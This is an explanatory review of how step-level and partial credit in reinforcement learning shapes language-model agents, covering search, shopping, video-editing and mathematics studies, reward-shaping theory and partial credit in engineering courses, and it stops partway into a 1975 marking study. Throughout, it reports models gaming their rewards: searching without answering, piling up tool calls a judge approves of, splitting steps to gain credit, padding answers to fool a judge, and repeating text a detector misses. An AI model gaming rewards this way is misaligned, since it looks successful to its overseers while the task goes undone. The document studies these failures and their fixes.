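Of the studies behind these cases, Chen and colleagues' early experiment and Liu and colleagues' VPPO credited only the steps before the first error in a failed attempt. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) and *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used process reward in general, which can reward approved steps anywhere in an attempt, successful or not. The results of these two papers are less direct evidence about prefix credit, but they show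 what can happen when steps earn a reward of their own.

### Browsing without buying, searching without answering

Before Chen and colleagues developed their method of rewarding an agent for the conditions it has met, they tried a simpler rule. A language model read each failed attempt and identified the first turn where the agent went wrong. Every turn before that one earned credit, with the earliest turns earning the most. The researchers added this credit to GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, and tested the combination in three environments.

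In ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, the agent has up to 50 actions for a task such as putting two bars of soap in the garbage can. In WebShop, the simulated store, it has up to 15. In Search-R1, it has four turns to answer a factual question using Wikipedia. One question asks for the birth date of a Uruguayan former footballer identified only by a member of his management team. A good agent looks up the team member, learns that the manager is Gus Poyet, looks up Poyet and gives the date.

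| Environment | Result compared with GiGPO alone |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Success rose by 3.2 percentage points |
| WebShop | The shopping score fell by 42 points |
| Search-R1 | Success fell to 0 percent |

In WebShop, the rule credited seven turns of browsing without a purchase, although the store gives no score unless the agent buys something. In Search-R1, 96 percent of attempts never gave an answer. An agent that looks up Poyet's birth date and then keeps searching without answering makes no factual mistake but still fails the task.

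Chen and colleagues blame both failures on the same flaw. The rule rewarded preparation but not the commitment step, which was buying in one case and answering in the other.

GiGPO also compares whole attempts by their outcome, which should have favoured finishing. But once an agent has almost stopped answering, every attempt in a group fails and this comparison gives no signal, while searches can still receive credit. This may be why the search agent's score fell to zero instead of levelling off above it.

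These early runs used different settings from the paper's main results, and Chen and colleagues present them as their reason for developing a different method. The gain in ALFWorld is the difference between the best scores reached during training. It could easily be noise, since the published GiGPO scores for that game have uncertainties of 1.3 to 4.7 points. The two losses are much too large to dismiss as noise. GiGPO scored 84.9 in WebShop in a later run by the same team, so a loss of 42 points would be about half of that.

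### Why were the household tasks spared?

Chen and colleagues point to the structure of the tasks. In a household chore, the agent has to find an object, pick it up, perhaps heat or clean it, and put it in the right place. Each step makes the next one possible, so crediting everything before the first error comes close to crediting progress.

The requirements in a shopping request are mostly separate. Choosing the wrong size doesn't undo the choice of the right colour, but a first-error rule gives no credit for a colour chosen after the wrong size. The rule may therefore have harmed the shopping agent both by rewarding browsing and by giving no credit for good choices made after a mistake, but the experiment can't separate these two effects.

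Order can't be the whole explanation, because the search questions also have to be solved in order. The agent has to identify Poyet before it can look up his birth date. A more likely explanation is how the tasks end. A household game ends when the last object is in place, so the last piece of work also finishes the task. A search agent has to decide that it knows enough and then answer, and a shopping agent has to decide to buy, but the first-error rule gave no credit for either decision.

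Bad habits can also develop in household tasks. In another early ALFWorld experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model whenever it made progress towards a milestone, without penalizing lost progress. Their method was a general form of process reward that did not search for a first error. Between the first and second halves of training, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 percent. Under this rule, an agent can get more reward by undoing a step and doing it again. A version that also subtracted reward for lost progress avoided the decline.

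The search habit returned in the team's later, more careful experiments. They used their dependency-graph method to credit the agent for each required fact it found, but didn't separately reward it for answering. The agent did best on validation questions at training step 80, when it answered 36.9 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 39.5 percent for GiGPO at its best point. From step 330 on, it ran three searches on every validation question and got none right. When the researchers added a reward for answering and a penalty for never answering, the collapse didn't happen.

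This second collapse is better evidence than the first because the runs with and without the answering terms otherwise used the same setup. It also shows that the problem isn't limited to first-error credit, since crediting real progress can produce the same habit if the reward for finishing is too small. The habit took hundreds of training steps to appear, so a shorter experiment would have produced an agent only slightly worse than GiGPO.

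### Doing too much of what the judge approves

Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of task:

- **Content Selection:** choose the shots that belong in a stretch of the trailer
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put the chosen shots in order
- **Rough Cut:** decide where each shot starts and ends
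- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, then produce the finished video

The agent has at most 100 turns, and an attempt that delivers no valid file scores zero.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn three times. It gave +1 for finding relevant new information, for a correction that the agent had verified or for an edit that clearly advanced the task. It gave 0 for routine operations and −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something and persistent repetition. The researchers compared each turn's average score with the scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task, then added half of the result to the usual GRPO advantage. Fixed formulas graded the finished work on the first two kinds of task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to grade it on the last two.

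The researchers trained one agent with outcome reward alone, one with fixed-weight step rewards, and one with step rewards whose weight fell to zero partway through training. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Average of the first three tasks | Fine Cut | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.56 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
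| Step rewards, fixed weight | 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Step rewards, decaying weight | 0.57 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and 44 percent of its attempts hit a limit on turns or text. After about update 30 of 50, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. It kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a final result. It took 85 turns on average to put a set of shots in order, compared with 32 for the agent trained on outcomes. In Content Selection it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and close to the 0.478 that an agent would score by selecting every shot.

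The behaviour the judge approved of was useful in moderation. Outcome reward alone raised the number of images the agent looked at per attempt from 32 to 84, presumably because looking at the footage leads to better edits. The fixed step rewards raised it to 144. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding inspection and reasoning helped at first, but that the agent later overused both and had too few turns left to finish.

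The judge had a rule against repetition, but it applied only when the agent ran exactly the same command and got the same output over three consecutive turns. An agent that looked at a slightly different frame each time would not have broken the rule.

Unlike on the other tasks, even the fixed step rewards improved on outcome reward on Fine Cut. One likely reason is that the agent had little room to waste more turns. The untrained model already took 87 turns on these tasks, and the agent with fixed step rewards took 85. The judge also had more to correct, since it rated 36 percent of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as negative, compared with 9 to 12 percent on the other tasks. Separating good turns from bad ones should help most where attempts contain many of both.

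### What happened when the step rewards faded out

In the decaying-weight run, the step rewards had their full weight for the first 20 updates. The weight fell to zero over the next 10 and stayed there for the last 20. The tasks, the judge and the number of updates were the same as in the fixed-weight run, but the agent finished far more often than in that run and scored higher on every kind of task.

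This result suggests that the continued step rewards caused the decline. Long training alone can't explain it, because both agents trained for 50 updates. The first 20 updates of step rewards did no lasting damage and seem to have helped, since the agent that stopped receiving them at that point scored 0.293 on Fine Cut, compared with 0.201 for the agent trained only on outcomes. The agent that stopped receiving step rewards also kept some of the approved behaviour, looking at 130 images per attempt and writing longer reasoning than any other agent.

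Some of the excess tool use also remained. Twenty updates after the step rewards ended, the agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes, and 6.2 percent of its attempts hit a limit, compared with 0.3 percent for the outcome-trained agent.

The comparison doesn't show whether the judge was rewarding the wrong things or the reward was too large by that stage of training. A run with a small constant weight would help show which, but Zhao and colleagues report only one constant weight, 0.5. The size of the weight probably matters, because Tao and colleagues' search agents also lost most of their gain when turn credit had a large weight. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong, and they trained each version only once. The difference between 44 and 6 percent is still large enough to take seriously, but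 the exact schedule may not suit other tasks.

### Cutting the work into smaller steps

VPPO credits the correct steps before the first error, but the model sets where each step ends. Liu and colleagues told it to label its reasoning "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and their software split the solution at those labels. The model could therefore change how much text earned credit by moving the labels, without changing its mathematics.

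Suppose a solution contains a step of 100 tokens with a mistake in the last 20. VPPO treats the whole step as wrong, so none of its text earns credit. If the model splits the same text into five steps of 20 tokens, the first four are correct, so their 80 tokens earn credit.

The reward for a failed attempt is α however long the prefix is. But splitting the step places that reward later, so more text comes before it and gets credit. Training then makes that text more likely, including the labels that split the step.

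When Liu and colleagues credited the whole correct prefix, the average number of steps in the model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rose sharply during training. In one example, the model has to find a − b from four equations involving the functions f, g and h. The version trained this way takes 26 steps and states one of the given equations twice, at steps 6 and 13. The version trained with a shortened prefix gets the same correct answer in 4 steps.

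The shortened prefix leaves out the last stretch before the first error, which Liu and colleagues made as long as the problem statement. If the problem in the example above is 60 tokens long, splitting the faulty step still extends the credited prefix by 80 tokens, but 60 of those come from earlier steps and were previously uncredited. Only 20 tokens of the newly split text gain credit, instead of 80, so training encourages splitting much less.

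This substantially reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter base model's average scores on the eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0 |
| VPPO, whole correct prefix | 34.4 |
| VPPO, leaving out a tenth of the solution's length | 34.5 |
| VPPO, leaving out 200 tokens | 34.9 |
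| VPPO, leaving out the length of the problem statement | 35.4 |

Crediting the whole prefix gained 0.4 points over the comparable version of GRPO, and shortening the prefix added another 1.0. Step splitting was therefore a much milder problem than never answering, since the model still did slightly better than with outcome reward. But most of VPPO's advantage on this model depended on controlling step splitting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best length to leave out may differ in other settings and that the method still relies on labels the model writes itself.

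### Longer solutions in *ScalePRM*

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman and colleagues saw the same habit under process reward in general. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with several reward schemes. One of them used this formula:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 if the judge accepts the whole solution

A solution with four correct steps and one wrong step earns 0.32 from the first part. If the model splits each correct step in two, eight of the nine steps are correct and the first part rises to 0.36, even though the mistake remains.

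The average number of steps rose steadily under this scheme. The model solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, by which time it was spreading simple additions over several steps. This scheme had the lowest test accuracy of the four the researchers compared. The same judge supplied both parts of the reward, so the reward did not depend on the known answer. VPPO does check the final answer, which may be one reason its models were less affected.

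A second scheme in *ScalePRM* resembles sparing good beginnings. When the judge rejects a solution, the scheme penalizes only the wrong steps and gives the correct ones an advantage of zero. When the judge accepts a solution, the scheme reinforces only the correct steps. This scheme reached the highest test accuracy of the four, at 44.0 percent, but without a penalty on the number of steps it led to even more splitting. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judge struggled with long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. That leaves little to penalize in a rejected solution. Sparing correct steps, as Cliff does at λ = 0, may therefore not be enough to prevent splitting if the judge is weaker on long solutions.

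A third scheme divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model learned the opposite habit. It put its whole solution into one step, because a solution with a single approved step earned the full step reward.

Models can also exploit rewards for whole responses. In other runs, the only reward was the judge's verdict on the full response, with no rules about its format. The models learned to add an unrelated problem that they could already solve, and the judge approved the response because of it. Their reward reached the maximum while their accuracy fell to nearly zero. These runs used no step rewards, so the failure came from how easily the judge was fooled.

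### How well have the researchers tested the causes?

All four teams measured the habits directly, by counting unanswered questions, tool calls, attempts that hit a limit or steps per solution. They tested their explanations for the habits less consistently. The strongest evidence for those explanations comes from changing the reward and seeing the habit shrink, as happened with the answering terms in Search-R1, the decaying weight in video editing and the shortened prefix in VPPO.

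Other explanations are the researchers' own inferences. Chen and colleagues didn't report a shopping run that kept the first-error rule and added a reward for buying, so they haven't shown that the lack of that reward caused the 42-point loss. Errors by the judge could also have contributed. For example, it may have marked the last turn as the first error in attempts that ended without a purchase, which would have credited all the browsing before it. Zhao and colleagues call their account of overused behaviour one possible interpretation, and Rahman and colleagues infer from the low number of steps marked wrong that their judge assessed long solutions poorly.

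The models were small. VPPO's comparison of whole and shortened prefixes used a model with 4 billion parameters, *ScalePRM* used one with 7 billion, and the video editor had 9 billion. Chen and colleagues don't give a model size with their first-error results, but the agents in their main experiments have 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at finishing its work, or it might learn faster what the judge rewards, and these experiments don't show which.

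## Why does partial reward change what the agent prefers?

An agent that is rewarded for its steps can earn more by continuing to take them than by finishing the task. "Prefers" here means only that training pushes the agent's policy towards whatever earns more reward on average, so we can work out the direction of that push by comparing average rewards.

### Answer now or keep searching

Suppose a search agent has four turns left. It has already found all the useful evidence it will find, and if it answers, it has a 20 percent chance of being right. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Every valid search earns 0.1, even if it finds nothing new. Answering now earns 0.2 on average, while four more searches with no answer earn 0.4.

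Searching n times, with each search worth c, earns more reward on average than answering immediately when n × c is greater than p, the chance that the immediate answer is right. With four searches, the preference flips at p = 40 percent if each search is worth 0.1, and at 20 percent if each is worth 0.05.

The agent can do even better by searching three times and answering on its last turn, which earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. So the credit first trains the agent to delay its answer. On the last turn, another search is worth 0.1 and an answer is worth p, so searching again earns more only if p is below 0.1.

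| Chance of being right | Answer now | Search three times, then answer | Search four times, never answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Weak policies early in training are therefore most at risk. With more practice, an agent that is right 5 percent of the time might reach 50 percent, and answering would then clearly earn more reward than not answering. But the agent has to answer to learn which answers are right, and training is making it answer less often. This could be why the Search-R1 agent stopped answering.

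How a method rewards steps matters as well as how much it rewards them. Under VPPO, the reward for a failed attempt would be α no matter how many searches the agent made, and a right answer would raise it to 1, so the agent would always gain by answering.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures to the form of the extra reward and proved that another form avoids them. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a bicycle. Every move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward has a total reward of 2,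 while a move back still has a reward of -1. The rider can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip.

This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. They rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but didn't penalize it for heading away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent loses progress. Potential-based shaping gives each state a progress score, Φ, called its potential. The extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

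F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. When γ is 1, F is the change in the score. In the bicycle example, moving back now subtracts an extra 3 from the agent's reward, so the agent loses 2 on a round trip.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that when episodes have a limited length, Φ must be zero at the end of every episode. This requirement fixes the search example. Suppose Φ is 0.1 for each valid search so far, so it is 0.2 after two. Each further search still earns 0.1, but when the episode ends, Φ drops to zero and the agent loses everything its searches earned.

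| Choice | Average reward for the answer | With 0.1 per search | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Search three times, then answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Search four times, never answer | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 |

Answering is better than never answering by 0.2, the same margin as without any extra reward. Answering now and answering later are equally good, as they should be when the extra searches find nothing.

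Shaping lowered every row by exactly 0.2, the potential at the moment of choice. To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting the later ones:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

The potentials in the middle cancel. If the episode ends after the third step, Φ₃ is zero and only −Φ₀ remains. Write Q(s, a) for the average total reward from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Then

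Q with shaping (s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the ranking of the actions can't change, even if Φ is a bad measure of progress. Klassen points out that the equation holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal at the original task.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. Fu and colleagues' point matching uses such knowledge. Its score doesn't return to zero, but no failed attempt can score higher than a correct answer.

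The final zero for Φ is easy to leave out. If Φ kept its final value in the search example, the agent would keep the 0.4 from the four searches. Chen and colleagues' dependency-weighted progress score also keeps its final value, and they don't claim that it preserves the best policy.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time milestone bonuses stop an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which attempts it prefers. For example, an agent with one turn left might open a new page for a one-time bonus of 0.3 instead of giving an answer worth 0.2.

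Bonuses for good working habits carry the same risk. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) trains a controller that chooses an agent's next operation, such as retrieving information, checking a result or submitting the work. Yi and Song prove that a bonus for an action such as checking can change which policy is best. Their controller therefore gets no bonus for checking, and learns to check only when attempts that include it turn out better.

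### What is left for a failed beginning?

The cancellation that keeps the best policy the same also removes the credit for a good beginning. The failed jacket purchase is an example, if we use the made-up chances of success from the earlier table as the potential and apply no discounting.

| Step | Potential before | Shaping reward | Total from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
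| 2. Opens the right jacket | 0.30 | +0.25 | −0.30 |
| 3. Selects black | 0.55 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| 4. Selects large | 0.65 | −0.55 | −0.65 |
| 5. Buys | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Selecting black earns 0.10 immediately, but a method that uses full returns credits each step with all the reward from that step onwards, so the total for selecting black also includes the losses from the wrong size and the purchase. That total is −0.55, the negative of the potential before the step, and the other good steps also have negative totals.

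Shaping doesn't teach the agent to avoid black, because successful attempts that pass through the same state also have 0.55 subtracted from their reward of 1. A number subtracted from every return at a state, whatever the action, is called a baseline. It can reduce the noise in training updates, but it doesn't change their average direction.

Shaping has no effect when a method gives each attempt a single total reward, as GRPO does. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so shaping lowers every total by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the change.

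A method could instead credit each step only with its own shaping reward, so that selecting black keeps its +0.10. This works if the potential is the current policy's true chance of success, because the change in potential is then the step's advantage. Outcome reward would give the same credit on average over many attempts, but with more noise. If the potential is based on the number of searches, however, each search keeps its 0.1 and the loss falls only on the last step, so the agent would again learn to keep searching.

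Prefix credit therefore involves a trade-off. If the agent keeps the credit after failing, it can change which policy is best, and preventing that means the credit adds no preference of its own. The trade-off is sharpest when a policy never succeeds, because its true chance of success is zero everywhere and a potential based on that chance gives no credit to any step. Anything the agent learns from those failures then comes from the designer's idea of progress, which may be wrong.

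### What shaping can do for learning speed

Shaping can still help an agent learn faster, especially if the agent estimates how good each action is. Q-learning, for example, stores a value for every action in every state and updates it after each step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ to the starting values. A good potential can therefore lead the agent towards promising states before its first success.

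A bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent has to reach a goal, the time to find it can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. If they are too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least when each action always has the same effect.

Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward remaining. In a harder version, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Shaping made learning faster in both. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that later studies also found faster learning, but mostly in grid worlds and other small systems.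 Most successful robot training has used simpler extra rewards that aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

GRPO keeps no table of values, so it can't benefit from this head start. A method that gives each step its own return might benefit from a less noisy signal.

Designers who want a language model to judge progress can use its score as the potential instead of as a direct reward. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends this because bad scores used directly can change which policy is best. It also warns that the guarantee that the best policy stays the same no longer strictly holds if more than about 1 percent of the model's outputs are malformed or out of range.

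Sources differ on whether the judge may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover one that changes along with the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee holds even when the potential changes. The two positions are compatible if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same value it received on entering, because the credits then cancel.

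### Thinking without solving

Mathematics models can face a version of the answer-or-search choice within a single solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step scores taught models to write introductory thinking without then solving the problem. They call their method for avoiding this PURE.

The paper's example is a failed solution with nine steps. The first three are thinking, and the other six are attempts to solve the problem. A process reward model (PRM) gives correct steps positive scores and wrong ones negative scores. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

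| Step | PRM score | Sum from this step on | PURE's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Correct solving step | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. First wrong step | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Correct solving step | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Wrong step | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Wrong step | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
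| 9. Wrong step | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With the sum, the three thinking steps get large positive credit and every solving step gets negative credit, including the two correct ones. The model can raise its reward by thinking more and solving less.

PURE values a solution by its worst step instead. In the exact version, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Here the first seven steps would get −0.70. Adding more good steps no longer raises the total.

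In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score r by a weight:

weight = exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

Steps with low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step. The table uses T = 1, which spreads the weight widely, while the experiments used T = 0.1. The table also leaves out the comparison with other attempts.

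PURE avoids the bad habit partly by not rewarding the correct beginnings of failed attempts. In the table, all four correct steps before the first error receive negative credit, much as they would under outcome reward, and the first error receives the largest penalty.

With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25, even when it also earned reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, its average on five benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. With the minimum score instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3 percent using only the PRM and 53.3 percent with the same added reward for correct answers. With outcome reward alone, it reached 48.3 percent.

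Most of the combined reward's 5-point lead over outcome reward comes from one contest, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5 compared with 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is less than a point. The combined reward also did best on the other two models, beating outcome reward by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so the benefit probably isn't just luck on one contest. Training with the PRM also took about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

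The minimum still doesn't reward finishing. If the solution in the table had stopped after three thinking steps, its worst score would have been 0.75, as high as many complete solutions could get. In every run that used only the PRM, the model eventually learned to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a step can't take into account that no solution follows. Rewarding correct answers on some problems helped prevent this behavior.

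Another collapse came from the baseline. One version of PURE reduced each step's score by the average score per step in the other attempts. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total score of 0.5. A solution with two steps ends up with 0.3, while one with ten steps ends up with −0.5. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, as a model also did under one of the schemes in *ScalePRM*. Cheng and colleagues solved this by averaging over a fixed maximum number of tokens instead of over steps.

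The last collapse began when the answer checker started to accept long, repetitive solutions as correct. This happened at update 361 of a run with doubled process rewards, and by update 365 training had collapsed. Treating detected repetition as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. Changing how the step scores are combined would not have fixed the checker.

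### When the best answer still earns the most

Partial reward can hold back learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how training can get stuck on mediocre outputs. Their simplest model has one prompt and a fixed set of possible outputs that have nothing in common. The policy keeps a number, called a logit, for each output, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, each logit changes at this rate:

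rate = probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

An output that the policy rarely produces therefore gains slowly, however good it is. In one simulation, the best output earns 1 and starts with a probability of 5 percent. A mediocre output earns 0.8 and starts at 50 percent. Three bad outputs earn −1 and share the rest. The average reward is 0, so the rates are

- best output: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
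- mediocre output: 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40

The mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, and the best output's probability falls at first. Once the policy almost always produces the mediocre output, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output is then very rare and only about 0.2 better than average, so its probability recovers extremely slowly.

Now suppose the mediocre output also earns −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, the best output's rate is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the mediocre output's rate is −0.05. The policy moves straight towards the best output. Scoring a nearly right output as badly as a useless one helps here, even though it looks like an error in the reward.

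Shang and colleagues prove that the mediocre reward can delay training by any amount if the best output starts out rare enough. If that output's starting probability is p, training takes at least on the order of (1/p)^(14/13) with the mediocre reward and at most on the order of 1/p without it. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks.

The result depends on the outputs having nothing in common. If learning the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, partial reward doesn't necessarily prevent the policy from learning the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of similar outputs, penalizing the mediocre one can stop the policy from ever reliably producing the best.

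This distinction seems important for prefix credit. An agent that buys the right jacket in the wrong size has taken most of the steps in the correct purchase, so rewarding those steps may help it learn to buy the right size. By contrast, an attempt that only searches gives the agent no practice at answering. But the theory treats each output as a whole, and Shang and colleagues leave multi-step tasks to future work.

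They also tested partial reward on real language models. They added two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with GRPO. Partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, while all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only for following both.

In one pair, the model had to start its response with a verb and start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, it was much better at one of these than the other. With partial reward, it learned only the easier one. With all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on producing enough fully correct responses by chance.

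In another pair, the two requirements were to include exactly 13 numbers and to put each word on its own line. The model started out about equally good at both, and both kinds of reward worked well. Shang and colleagues found the same contrast between uneven and even pairs in two other small models.

Uneven difficulty doesn't always cause trouble. In two further tests with uneven pairs, Qwen3-1.7B learned both instructions in each pair with partial reward. With all-or-nothing reward, it learned both instructions in one pair and neither in the other. The researchers chose pairs to illustrate different behaviours, so the results don't measure how often each behaviour occurs.

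A possible compromise is to start with partial reward and remove it later. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which this schedule worked better than using all-or-nothing reward from the start, on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing agent also did best when its step rewards faded out partway through training.

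## Does partial credit teach human students bad habits?

Partial credit probably encourages some students to settle for half-understood work, but researchers have rarely tested its effect in isolation. The largest reported gains from stricter marking come from courses that also changed exams, homework and teaching at the same time. Immediate feedback on individual steps, which is different from giving credit for them, has generally worked well in tutoring, although some students misuse it.

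### Memorize, match and write it down

Averill, Roccabianca and Recktenwald (2019), in *A Multi-Instructor Study of Assessment Techniques in Engineering Mechanics Courses*, report a three-year study of a second-year Michigan State University course on how solid objects deform under load. They had concluded from informal classroom experiments and hundreds of conversations that most students were studying to "maximize partial credit". These students memorized solved problems, matched each exam question to the most similar one, and wrote down its solution with a few changes to make it look relevant. This was often enough to pass, because markers gave points for a "correct approach" and couldn't easily tell understanding from imitation.

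Suppose a student has memorized the solution for a car that starts from rest, and the exam asks about a car that speeds up from 10 to 20 metres per second over 50 metres. The right equation is 400 − 100 = 100a, so the acceleration is 3 m/s². The student writes 400 = 100a and gets 4. A marker looking for the right kind of equation might still give most of the points.

The researchers allowed only three marks for each problem:

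- 100 percent for a right answer with complete, clear working
- 80 percent for a wrong answer caused by one or two minor errors
- 0 for a wrong answer caused by anything else

An error is minor only if it is a slip, such as a mistake in arithmetic or units or a misread number, and the final answer would have been right without it. A student who sets up the car problem correctly but works out 400 − 100 as 200 meets both conditions and earns 80 percent. The student who left out the starting speed would also have reached the right answer, 3, without that error, but gets 0 because the error is a misunderstanding of the physics. The second condition excludes solutions that no small correction could fix, including unfinished ones.

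Markers at first gave credit only for right answers. To get the 80 percent, students had to find their own mistake and appeal in writing.

On the final exam, sections taught with the new method averaged 15 to 30 points higher out of 100 than conventional sections, which a different instructor taught. When that instructor switched to the new method in the last semester, the average was 19 to 25 points higher than in their two earlier sections, so a weaker instructor can't explain the gap.

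### How much of the gain came from the marking?

The marking was one change among many. The new sections replaced two midterm exams and graded homework with ten or twelve exams, counting repeat attempts. Students in these sections also got new questions on every exam and step-by-step guides to each type of problem. Averill and colleagues say that the repeated, spaced practice of so many exams probably played a large role.

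The researchers also marked everyone's final exam by the new rule. The conventional students had earned points for nearly right solutions all semester, but on the exam such solutions could earn nothing. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a useful habit of finishing and checking work rather than a better understanding of mechanics. The researchers don't report how the sections would have compared under ordinary marking, and they advise against introducing stricter marking alone.

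A trial at Cornell University came closer to that. Ritz, Dimiduk and van Paridon (2020), in *Effect of Mastery-graded Exams on Student Outcomes in Statics and Mechanics*, used the same three marks and dropped the written homework grade. They gave only two midterms, however, and students could retake parts of each up to twice. They marked the final exam both ways.

| Final exam marking | Strict section | Partial-credit section |
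|---|---|---|
| With partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| Strict | 51.5 | 46.0 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one under strict marking came very close. The strict section also had the more experienced instructor, which should have helped it. Scores on a separate test of concepts did not differ significantly either.

Some of the Cornell students changed how they studied. Five said they now worked practice problems through to a full, accurate solution, when before they might have stopped just short. Others mostly reported stress, and one wrote, "I am scared so I study more."

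Ritz and colleagues think that having fewer exams is the main likely reason they didn't reproduce the Michigan State result. Averill, Recktenwald and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Holistic Implementation of SMART Assessment*, likewise say that the few unsuccessful attempts to use their method each left out important parts of it. That may be right, but if the method depends on those other parts, its successes are weak evidence about partial credit. The same applies to the result in *A New Assessment Model, Modified for Use in Dynamics* (Recktenwald, Bush and Averill, 2020), which adapted the method for another course. In that course, 68.5 percent of students reached minimum competency on a common exam problem, compared with 27.1 percent under the traditional method.

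### An experiment that changed only the marking

An older and much smaller experiment better isolates the effect of marking. In *A study of the effects of different scoring plans on student performance*, Pawliczek (1975) taught two sections of an introductory accounting course the same way but had their work marked differently for six weeks.

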